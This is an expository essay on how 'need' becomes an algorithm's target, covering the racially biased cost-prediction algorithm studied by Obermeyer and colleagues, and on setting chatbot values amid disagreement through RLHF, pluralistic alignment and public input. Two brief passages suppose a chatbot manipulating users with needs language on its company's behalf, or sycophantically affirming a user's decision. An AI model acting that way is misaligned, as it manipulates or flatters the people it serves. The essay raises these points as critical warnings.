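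Wolfe and colleagues interviewed 14 certified trainers in the method. They asked 13 ordinary users of online messaging to keep diaries for six days and then sketch designs that would help or hinder empathy. One participant drew a melting ice cube that would appear on screen to slow an angry reply. From this material, Wolfe and colleagues derived three principles: help people act intentionally, keep them present to one another, and direct their attention to needs instead of blame. They also named a problem, "Empathy Fog", in which neither the recipient nor even the sender can tell how much care went into a message AI helped write.

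They conclude that AI can direct people's attention to emotional needs but can't meet the ones that require another person. The study can't establish this because it was too small and didn't measure whether anyone's needs were met. They acknowledge that psychologists have rarely studied Nonviolent Communication. They don't cite Human and Watkins, Maslow, Ryan and Deci, or Doyal and Gough, which is some further evidence of silos.

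*SpeakSoftly* (2026) draws on their framework in a tool for couples. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) uses Ryan and Deci's three needs to interpret why people confide in chatbots. *ENPMR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support systems, sorts users' needs into categories much like Maslow's, including physiological needs, love and belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. If a user writes that she has lost her job, one system might check for a threat to her esteem, another for a loss of competence or autonomy, and a third for the need behind her anger. All three could be described as serving her needs, but a good score on one list wouldn't show that a system would do well on another.

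The trainers Wolfe and colleagues interviewed also worried about power. One warned that the language of needs is "weaponized" when people use it to get their own way. A chatbot that has learned this language from a benchmark could use it the same way to serve the company that runs it.

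## Turning need into something an algorithm can predict

Suppose the health service team tests four possible targets on four patients, with two places to give. Cost is what each patient's care cost last year. Self-rated need is the patient's own rating from 0 to 10. Expected benefit is how much the extra care would lower the patient's chance of going into hospital next year, so 0.25 means a drop of 25 percentage points.

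| Patient | Past cost (£ thousands) | Chronic conditions | Self-rated need | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.05 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 9 | 0.10 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.30 |
| **Highest two** | **A and C** | **B and D** | **C and D** | **A and D** |

Each column reflects a different account of need and selects a different pair. The columns would still select different pairs if every figure in the table were exactly right, so the engineer can't settle the matter by collecting more records or training a better model. Comparing results doesn't settle it either, because each pair scores highest on the measure that selected it. Giving the places to A and D would prevent 0.55 admissions on average, more than giving them to any other pair. But B and D have ten chronic conditions between them, while A and D have seven.

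The team could combine the columns by rescaling each one so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then adding up each patient's values. D would score 2.21, A 2.05, C 1.87 and B 1.40, so D and A would get the places. If self-rated need counted double, C would overtake A, so whoever sets the weights is choosing between A and C.

Patient D has the lowest bill of the four, so D is left out of the pair chosen by cost but is in every other pair. American health systems used cost in this way for years.

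### An algorithm that predicted spending

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management". Much like the programme in the running example, these programmes offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

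The programmes were meant for the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate for individuals, so health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Developers then used future cost as a proxy for need. Among the four patients above, selecting by illness instead of benefit swaps A for B, and selecting by cost instead of illness removes both B and D.

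Researchers usually have to study such algorithms from the outside, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores and what later happened to the patients. The patients included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White people treated at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

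At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic identification, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes at any given score. Earlier clinical research suggests that the gap in blood pressure corresponds to a 7.6% difference in death rates, and the gap in diabetes severity to a 30% difference.

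To estimate how this affected access to the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it. Whenever the White patient was healthier, they swapped the two, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

These figures are often quoted, but the second comes from a simulation based on patients' actual illnesses, not from an algorithm. The paper's summary also describes both figures as shares of the patients "receiving additional help", although they cover only patients the algorithm identified automatically. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black.

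A second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. They trained the models in the same way but gave each a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
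|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target and fairly well on the other two, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. The last model's share is still well short of 46.5%, though a hospital could reach it using ordinary claims data.

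Doctors did little to correct the original scores. If the hospital had kept its enrollment rate for each band of scores but picked patients within the band at random, 18.3% of those enrolled would have been Black, which is statistically indistinguishable from the actual 19.2%. Enrolling the same number of patients, starting with those predicted to be in the worst health, would have raised the share to 29.2%. Human review therefore gives little protection against a badly chosen target if doctors mostly follow the scores.

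### Accurate about cost and wrong about illness

The algorithm was good at predicting what its builders had asked it to predict. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, for example, average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. If *R* is the score, *C* the cost that followed and *H* the number of chronic conditions, then

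E[*C* | *R*, Black] ≈ E[*C* | *R*, White], but

E[*H* | *R*, Black] > E[*H* | *R*, White].

An engineer who checked the first line would have found almost no bias. A clinician would be more likely to check the second, since a nurse is supposed to help people manage their illnesses.

Both lines can hold because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but some Black patients may have lacked transport or time off work, or had less reason to trust doctors, and some doctors may have treated them differently. Whatever the cause, if a Black patient's bill will be $1,801 lower than an equally ill White patient's, a model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the White patient higher. Improving the model's accuracy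 wouldn't fix this, and leaving race out of the inputs didn't either.

The builders had sensible reasons for using cost, since the programmes were partly meant to save money and insurers already had complete records of spending. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. But the evidence on care management suggests that these programmes don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost was therefore a doubtful target, even leaving race aside.

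Guerdan and colleagues' interviews with fifteen data scientists, seven in health care and eight in education, help to explain how such a target survives. The data scientists often treated validity flexibly, especially if they thought the stakes were low, but several insisted on a minimum accuracy. One wouldn't proceed with a project unless the model had at least a 70% chance of ranking a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, a common measure of accuracy. Another, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, began with heart disease but found it hard to predict and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to measurements already among the model's inputs. This was tolerable because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method. But a team that works this way on a real programme can drift towards whatever it can best predict from its database,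 which for insurers is often cost.

Some teams were more demanding. One had built an accurate model for coeliac disease, then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill. The model might therefore fail on everyone else, a problem that a threshold of 0.7 wouldn't have revealed. The team found no way round this and dropped the project.

### What developers, researchers and regulators did next

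The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 insured patients, and got the same result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it then changed only the algorithm's target, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues also offered other organisations free help with their algorithms, according to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

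At least one other developer adopted the study's test. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, checked two of its models, intended for people on the public insurance programme Medicare, and reported no indication of racial bias. The firm was testing its own products, and even if the result is right, it means only that Black and White patients with the same score were about equally sick. It doesn't show that the scores identify the people a programme would help most.

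Obermeyer and colleagues later wrote an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes. In their experience, algorithms that predict the wrong target are far more common than algorithms that fail to predict the right one. They advise focusing on the target rather than the inputs, because an algorithm that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) add in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others.

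The advice about inputs goes slightly too far. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the data from the 2019 study to train simple and complex models to predict future cost, and then tested how well they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases. Leaving out some inputs could make a model both more accurate about illness and fairer. For example, living near a hospital might raise a patient's bill without making her sicker. A model trained without addresses would then predict cost less well and illness better. Developers who can't get a better target than cost can still leave out inputs like this.

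*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a statistical test for models that predict yes or no. Developers name an outcome the model should not predict, such as race, and one or more acceptable stand-ins for what they want to predict. The model passes only with strong evidence that its average error, adjusted for how common each outcome is, is higher for the forbidden outcome than for every acceptable one. In an example about university admissions, the model passed for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive, because the data may be too weak.

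The 2019 algorithm might well have passed this test if developers had named race as the forbidden outcome and high cost as the acceptable one, since it predicted cost well and didn't use race. The test depends on developers suspecting the right problem. The health service might do better to name frequent appointments as the forbidden outcome and serious illness as the acceptable one. If the model predicted appointments just as well as illness, the team would have reason to worry that it was measuring access to doctors.

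*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) makes a less technical proposal, recommending a "proxy audit" before anyone uses an algorithm. Developers and health systems would ask what the target measures and for whom, and an independent auditor would check the answer. Comparing scores with clinical records for each group would have exposed the problem with cost. The article also recommends checking who enrols afterwards, because trust and language affect whether people accept a place even when an algorithm offers places fairly.

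American regulators have approached the problem through discrimination law. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) forbids discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that these include paper flowcharts as well as software, and tools that assess patients' health or decide who is eligible for care. Organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025 and to make reasonable efforts to find out where they use such tools. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that the health department's (HHS) reorganisation and changed priorities had made its enforcement plans less clear. HHS (2026) announced in June that a federal court had struck down part of the rule. It describes the decision as concerning gender identity and says that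 core protections remain, so the section on decision tools probably still stands.

This law could stop a hospital from using a target that disadvantages Black patients, but it doesn't specify what the hospital should predict instead. If the four patients in the first table were all of the same race, sex and age and none had a disability, the law would be little help in deciding which two should get the places.

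By late 2026 the case had become a standard warning. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) cites it in a discussion of insurance and notes that predicted spending alone may be the wrong criterion for finding people who would benefit from extra care. Cost is still a sensible target for an insurer estimating how much money to set aside.

### Whether a better proxy settles the matter

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases caused by a badly chosen target are fixable, and the 84% reduction is strong evidence that they can at least be greatly reduced. A health service that wants to find ill people should predict something other than total cost. Disagreement about what need is gives no reason to delay, because hardly anyone thinks that one of two equally ill patients needs less care because her doctors have spent less on her.

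But the two better targets in the experiment produced different groups. Predicting avoidable cost gave a group that was 21.0% Black, and predicting chronic conditions gave one that was 26.7% Black. Neither figure is correct by itself. Someone who wants to prevent emergencies has a reason to prefer the first target, and someone who wants nurses to manage long-term illness has a reason to prefer the second. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single, precise way to measure health.

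*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEquity, a method meant to choose between such targets automatically. It takes a small sample of patients and estimates how many records a neural network would need to learn what the high-risk patients in each racial group look like. If the estimates differ, the target probably picks out different kinds of people in the two groups. The estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the target was total cost, but showed no statistically significant difference when it was chronic conditions, so the method favours chronic conditions.

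This is a useful warning sign, and it needed only 1,024 patients. But two groups can be alike in ways that have little to do with need. For example, Black and White patients who broke a leg last year may be very similar, but a service still wouldn't want to give all its places to people with broken legs.

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost has a milder version of the same problem. A condition usually enters the records only after the patient has seen someone who can diagnose it. In the 2019 data, Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), despite being sicker. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the real gap in health was wider than the study found. The records of the 81-year-old woman whose bus route closed may show few active conditions, so switching from cost to conditions could leave her near the bottom of the list.

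Expected benefit raises a different difficulty because records show only how ill patients became under the care they got. Choosing a better variable from those records can't fully solve this problem. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* distinguishes a measurement of the right kind taken under the wrong conditions, as here, from a proxy of the wrong kind, such as cost in place of illness. The service could estimate benefit with a randomised trial of the programme, but it would still have to decide which benefit to measure.

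How much these choices matter in practice depends on how often the targets disagree. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, examined this with a public dataset that imitates the one from 2019. They combined predictions of total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions into one score and varied the weights:

score = α₁ × total cost + α₂ × avoidable cost + α₃ × chronic conditions, with α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1.

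Changing the weights could change the decision for nearly 5% of patients. Switching between models that predicted the same target almost equally well could change the decision for only about 1% to 2%. So a team is probably dividing its time badly if it spends months comparing models and an afternoon choosing the target.

When Watson-Daniels and colleagues selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the same whatever weights they gave the three targets. Those patients have a strong claim to a place, because a divided team can select them without settling its disagreement about targets. But the overlap was smaller when there were fewer places, and the health service can take only 500 of its 40,000 patients, or 1.25%. All three targets also came from the same kind of records, and none was self-rated need or expected benefit. Adding either could reduce the number of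 patients who are selected every time, but could not increase it.

For the remaining places, choosing the target amounts to deciding what "need" means in this programme. It would help to write each candidate target as a sentence that a nurse could say to a patient who had been turned down. "You didn't get a place because other people will cost us more next year" accurately describes the 2019 algorithm's rule, but few managers would defend it. "You didn't get a place because the visits would probably do more for other people" is easier to defend, though patient C, who rated her own need at 9 out of 10, might still disagree.

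## Setting an AI system's values when people disagree

A model that ranks patients involves one contested choice, its target, while a chatbot that gives advice involves thousands. Suppose the health service builds such a chatbot, and a woman writes that her father is 79, keeps falling and refuses to have a carer in the house. She asks whether she should arrange one anyway. Two possible answers are X, which advises her to respect his refusal and keep offering help, and Y, which advises her to arrange the carer. People who agree about the medical facts can still disagree about which answer is better, but the team has to train the chatbot to give some answer.

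### Principles that people can accept for different reasons

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem into a technical part, how to make an AI system reliably follow a set of values, and a normative part, which values to choose. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, thinks designers should choose values by looking for principles that people with different moral views can accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. The main candidates for that theory in Western philosophy all have strongly counterintuitive implications or leave a lot undecided. Even a designer who had found the true theory couldn't expect to convince everyone, because reasonable people hold different moral views, and building the theory into a powerful system would impose it on people who reject it.

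Designers can't avoid choosing between conflicting values by having an AI system learn values from human behaviour. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour to include, and what people do can be wrong. A chatbot trained on how families treat their elderly parents would also learn from the families who bully them.

Gabriel considers three procedures that might be fair. The first looks for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people already share but support for different reasons. Human rights are the leading example. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, and others because rights promote welfare. However, the most widely accepted rights only forbid certain harms, so they don't settle how a chatbot should answer most questions. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. People may also agree on a word but mean different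 things by it. A 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics found that they were converging on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them. The team had the same trouble with "by need".

The second procedure, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls, is to work out what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Someone who might turn out to be the father, the daughter or the carer has a reason to consider all three. But people can disagree about what anyone would choose behind the veil, and Gabriel expects the answer to vary with the kind of AI system.

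The third procedure combines people's actual views, by voting or some other rule, and its difficulty is mathematical. Suppose there is a third answer, Z, which advises moving the father into a care home, and that a third of people rank the answers X, Y, Z, a third Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, so a majority would prefer a different answer whichever one the chatbot gives. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others proved that every rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one breaks some condition that seems mild. Gabriel concludes that no perfect rule is likely and suggests combining the three procedures.

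### Three ways to handle a moral disagreement

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks what sort of problem a moral disagreement is. If two people disagree about whether the cinema is open, their opinions are evidence about a fact. If one wants to go skiing and the other snorkelling, there is no fact to discover, and they need a fair arrangement. Robinson assumes that there are moral facts, but argues that this doesn't settle which way to treat a moral disagreement. She sorts the proposals of AI researchers and philosophers into three kinds.

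A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle and largely ignores the details of the disagreement. The team might adopt the principle that a competent adult may refuse care, which gives X. If the designers pick the theory they believe, it may be false. If they use only principles that everyone accepts, they will soon meet a case that those principles don't cover. Robinson therefore considers moral solutions the weakest of the three, though looking for agreement is a sensible first step. Gabriel's first two procedures are moral solutions.

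A compromise solution takes people's conflicting views as input and looks for a fair outcome, for example by a vote in which X wins if 60% of people prefer it. One objection is that a fair vote can produce a wrong answer. Robinson compares this to choosing a theory of physics by popular vote. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) similarly objects that a fair process for negotiating standards may endorse harmful values if the negotiators hold them.

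An epistemic solution treats people's views as evidence about what is right. One version spreads the system's confidence over the rival views and picks the option with the best expected moral value. Suppose the chatbot's designers give X a 60% chance of being right and Y a 40% chance. If wrongly overriding the father does 10 units of moral harm, and wrongly leaving him to fall does 30, then

expected harm of X = 0.4 × 30 = 12,

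expected harm of Y = 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The chatbot should recommend Y, although most people prefer X. The weak point is that someone has to supply the 10 and the 30, and people who disagree about the father will probably disagree about those numbers too.

It is equally hard to say how much evidence a moral opinion provides. Suppose 100 people judge independently and split 60 to 40 in favour of X over Y, and that X and Y were equally likely to be right beforehand. If each person has a 60% chance of judging such questions correctly, the odds in favour of X are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1. If each has a 51% chance, X is only about 69% likely to be right. In the cinema example, the designers could estimate this chance by checking how often people had been right before, but nobody has a list of correct answers to moral questions to check against.

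Robinson compares the three kinds of solution on several grounds, including safety, predictability and whether people would accept the result, and finds no clear winner between compromise and epistemic solutions. She proposes choosing by moral risk, which combines the chance of a moral mistake with how bad it would be. Every design includes some contentious choices, and designers should prefer the least risky ones. For example, a vote based on what people buy on Amazon could be riskier than an epistemic solution based on the considered views of moral philosophers, but a vote based on better information about people's views might be safer.

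A person needs moral views to estimate moral risk, which is a problem for this proposal. Someone who cares most about independence will think Y is the riskier answer, while someone who cares most about safety will think X is. Robinson acknowledges this, noting that a convinced utilitarian wouldn't find it risky to build a utilitarian machine. Her proposal is still useful where the rival views agree about which mistakes would be worst. For example, nearly everyone would think it worse for the chatbot to help the daughter lock her father in than to give her a vague answer.

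### How preference training turns a split into a winner

Chatbot developers commonly use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works like a compromise solution, and the terms of the compromise are easy to miss. First, people called raters compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Second, developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* so that

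P(a rater prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_X − *r*_Y)).

If 60% of raters prefer answer X, its score is higher than the other answer's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

The second step preserves some information about the split, since a 95% majority would give a much larger gap of about 2.94. The third step can lose this information, because a chatbot that simply maximises its reward gives X every time, even if only 51% of raters preferred it.

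In practice, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. In the standard version, with a penalty weight β, the best the chatbot can do is to give the two answers in the ratio

P(X)/P(Y) = [P₀(X)/P₀(Y)] × e^(0.41/β),

where P₀ is how often the starting model gave each answer. If it gave them equally often, the trained chatbot gives X 60% of the time at a weight of 1, about 69% at 0.5 and about 98% at 0.1. The match with the raters at a weight of 1 depends on the even start. If the starting model had given X 80% of the time, the trained one would give it about 86% of the time. A developer who sets the penalty to keep the chatbot's writing fluent is therefore also deciding how often the minority's answer appears, perhaps without realising it.

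Two very different populations can also produce the same reward gap. In one, 60% of people firmly believe in respecting a refusal and 40% in preventing falls. In the other, everyone is torn and would choose to respect the refusal six times out of ten. The gap is 0.41 in both cases, but only the first population has a minority that always loses.

With more than two answers, even the majority can lose. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that preference training implicitly combines hidden differences between people by a Borda rule, which ranks options by how often they win against all the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank the three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. If the raters compare every pair equally often, the results are:

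| Answer | Wins against the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|
| X (respect the refusal) | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 1.2 |
| Y (arrange a carer) | 40% against X, 100% against Z | 1.4 |
| Z (move him to a care home) | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 0.4 |

Y now gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters still think X is the best answer. Including the care home, which everyone considers worse than a carer, changed the chatbot's advice.

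Some evidence suggests that tuning makes models' answers less varied. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave survey questions to language models before and after tuning and compared the spread of their answers with that of real populations. On their scale, where 0 means identical, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. It barely changed for GPT-3, and on a personality questionnaire the tuned GPT-3 was closer to people than the untuned one. This fits the arithmetic above but doesn't show that raters' choices caused the narrowing. One of the tuned models, Alpaca, learned by imitating example answers. These models are also old, and multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to how a chatbot would advise the daughter.

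### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to reflect several value systems instead of one averaged set of preferences. Sorensen and colleagues define three forms, and a system built on each would handle the daughter's question differently.

An Overton-pluralistic chatbot presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The chatbot would set out the case for X and for Y, though the daughter might reasonably complain that she already knew there were two sides. Someone also has to decide what counts as reasonable. If the team includes every answer with at least 5% support, it may include a cruel one and leave out a good one that few people have thought of. On a question with a well-supported answer, such as whether a frail man should have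 a flu vaccine, a balanced presentation would mislead. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they say that the language models of the time were bad at this.

A steerable chatbot adapts to a perspective that someone specifies. If the daughter says that her father's independence matters most to her, it recommends X. This is useful for many tasks, but developers must decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as a religion or a nationality can lead the model to stereotype people. A worse problem in this case is that the chatbot adapts to the daughter's perspective, although her father has to live with the advice.

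A distributionally pluralistic chatbot gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so it recommends X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time. A researcher who wants to try out a survey on simulated people needs this, but it is odd as advice, because if the daughter and her brother each ask separately, there is a 48% chance they will get opposite recommendations. The developers must also choose the population, and a chatbot that copies it faithfully would repeat harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them.

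Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions, and that each suits different uses. None of them helps much with the service's list of 500 patients, because the service can't show a range of lists or draw one at random for each nurse. For joint decisions, they describe a jury, whose members score each option separately before a formula combines the scores:

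*w* = [(1/*n*) Σ *j*ᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)),

where *j*ᵢ is the score from juror *i* and α sets how much the formula favours the least satisfied jurors. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average. As α grows, it approaches the lowest score on the jury. (At α = 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean.) Suppose 60 jurors give X a score of 9 and Y a 5, and 40 give X a 3 and Y a 6. X wins on the ordinary average, by 6.6 to 5.4, and still wins at α = 1. At α = 2, Y wins by about 5.4 to 5.0. The jury makes the disagreement visible, but someone still has to choose α.

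### What newer systems and tests measure

Researchers have since built systems of each kind. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives. An earlier method needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses data on how people's values are actually distributed, and remarks that few other papers try to train a model to match such a distribution. *PLURAL* (2026) uses a dataset of artificially generated preferences meant to reflect the values of different regions. People from India, Brazil and Japan judged the models trained on it more representative of their national values than the baseline models.

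The *PLURAL* result is encouraging because people from the countries concerned did the judging. But a model could move closer to what is typical of Japan and still hide disagreements among Japanese people, much as RLHF hides disagreements among raters.

Tests of coverage address this more directly. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two. Overton-Bench uses human judgements to measure how many of the viewpoints on a question a model represents. PluralEval groups the opinions in real online discussions by similarity and has another model check which groups an answer covers. A chatbot could do well on either test by listing ten opinions without explaining why anyone holds them.

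*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes a similar objection to coverage as a goal. People who value pluralism want to see conflicts of values while they deliberate, and no statistic about a model's range of outputs guarantees that they will. Suppose the daughter says she has decided on a carer and the chatbot congratulates her. The chatbot may have argued for X with thousands of other users, but that doesn't help her notice what her father would lose.

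An answer can also match a set of values by accident. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models apply an organisation's own way of making decisions. In one domain, models were about equally accurate in their decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's process. Similarly, one chatbot might recommend X because it respects refusals, and another because home care is expensive. A test on ordinary cases could easily miss the difference, which would appear once a patient asked for costly care.

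A more radical criticism is that the usual methods misrepresent values. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) points out that labels, rankings and scores often require people to put values on a common scale, although some philosophers think that certain values can't be compared that way. Sorensen and colleagues concede that most of machine learning is incompatible with that view. The critics may be right, but the daughter still has to decide whether to arrange a carer, even if safety and independence can't be measured on the same scale. The criticism gives designers a good reason to leave more of these decisions to people, but it is less helpful for decisions that somebody has to make for everyone, such as the service's list.

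### When suppressing disagreement does harm

The disagreements discussed so far have been about values. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that developers also lose knowledge when they discard disagreement. They call this danger perspectival homogenization, which occurs when part of a system's development unjustifiably removes or weakens relevant disagreement, for instance through majority voting, averaging or the choice of whom to consult.

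Suppose a chatbot tells a dialysis patient to eat more bananas. Bananas are high in potassium, which can be dangerous for people whose kidneys don't work. If 20% of raters know this and the developers take the majority verdict of five randomly chosen raters, they will flag the answer only about 6% of the time. There is a 67% chance that at least one of the five will object, so the developers often have the warning in their data and discard it. Whether the advice is safe is a question of fact, yet the raters' disagreement still matters. Fazelpour and Fleisher criticise the common assumption that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks and is noise in the rest.

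The loss can fall mainly on one group. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite systems that wrongly labelled posts in African American English as toxic, or failed to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech. They draw on standpoint theory, the view in feminist philosophy that people who have together examined and resisted a form of oppression often understand it better than others. Belonging to a group doesn't by itself give someone this understanding, so a developer who recruits a few more raters from a minority may gain false confidence, and would often do better to work with that minority's community organisations.

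Fazelpour and Fleisher want developers to preserve only some disagreements. Diversity of background may make little difference to a routine task. If raters explain their judgements, developers can give less weight to those that rest on a fallacy. Where experts have a justified consensus, a chatbot should present views roughly in proportion to their support, because equal treatment would exaggerate the support for outlying views. Equal treatment suits questions on which the competing views are equally well justified.

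They also suggest letting raters see one another's reasons. In the banana case, a single sentence about potassium would probably change the other four verdicts. But sharing reasons would take time, and a confident rater could talk the others into a mistake. Fazelpour and Fleisher base their advice mostly on research about groups in general, so they make a good case for trying it but don't show how much it would improve a particular chatbot. Their test also requires someone to judge which disagreements are relevant and which consensus is justified. A kidney specialist can do that in the banana case, but no such specialist exists for the daughter's question.

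### Asking the public

Some AI companies have asked the public directly how their chatbots should behave. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans vote on general rules for a chatbot and propose their own. OpenAI later used a different method, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests and explained the rankings.

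OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with this model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated procedure turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

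The 80% is hard to interpret because different patterns of disagreement could produce the same average. Everyone might disagree with the Spec on a fifth of the comparisons, or a fifth of the people might disagree with it on nearly all of them, which would be much more worrying. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among them for future research, although it acknowledges that on some matters no single default will satisfy everyone. The figure also depends on which requests OpenAI chose and on a model that had learned from human preferences.

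OpenAI published the data and acknowledges most of these limits. It also acknowledges that it didn't go back to participants to ask whether the proposed changes expressed what they meant. The company had some reason not to adopt every popular change, because participants judged single responses without weighing wider effects such as large-scale political manipulation.

The company still makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change to the Spec, that a broad group from across the company approves the final version, and that public feedback has led to many revisions. Staff were pleasantly surprised by how often they reached real consensus once they had written down the trade-offs precisely. Writing down trade-offs may help people agree, but people who chose to work for the same company are already more likely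 than most to do so.

### The disagreement that designers settle first

The 60:40 split is a disagreement among raters. To measure it, the designers must first decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the replies, and they can disagree about any of these. On the health service team, the engineer would collect thousands of quick choices between two answers. The economist would ask how much extra risk of a fall people would accept to keep an unwanted carer out of the house. The psychologist would want a tested questionnaire about independence and safety, and the ethnographer would want to spend an afternoon with the father.

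These decisions can reverse the result without any rater changing their mind, as adding the care home to the list of answers did earlier. The choice of raters can also reverse it. Suppose 80% of older people prefer X, but only 40% of people with elderly parents do. A panel with equal numbers of each gives X its 60%. If the team instead recruits from the chatbot's users, and nine in ten of them are asking about a parent, X gets 44% and loses.

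Research on pluralistic alignment often starts with a population and a set of preferences already in place. Sorensen and colleagues say they aren't trying to settle whom or what to align a model to. That is a reasonable limit for one paper, but a developer who follows their definitions still needs an answer. Some methods of eliciting values differ in more than scale. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes one, Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model helps interview people about the values they apply in particular situations and reconciles these into a target that the participants endorse. The ethnographer would probably prefer this to having people click on X or Y, though the engineer might ask how anyone could check the result on new cases.

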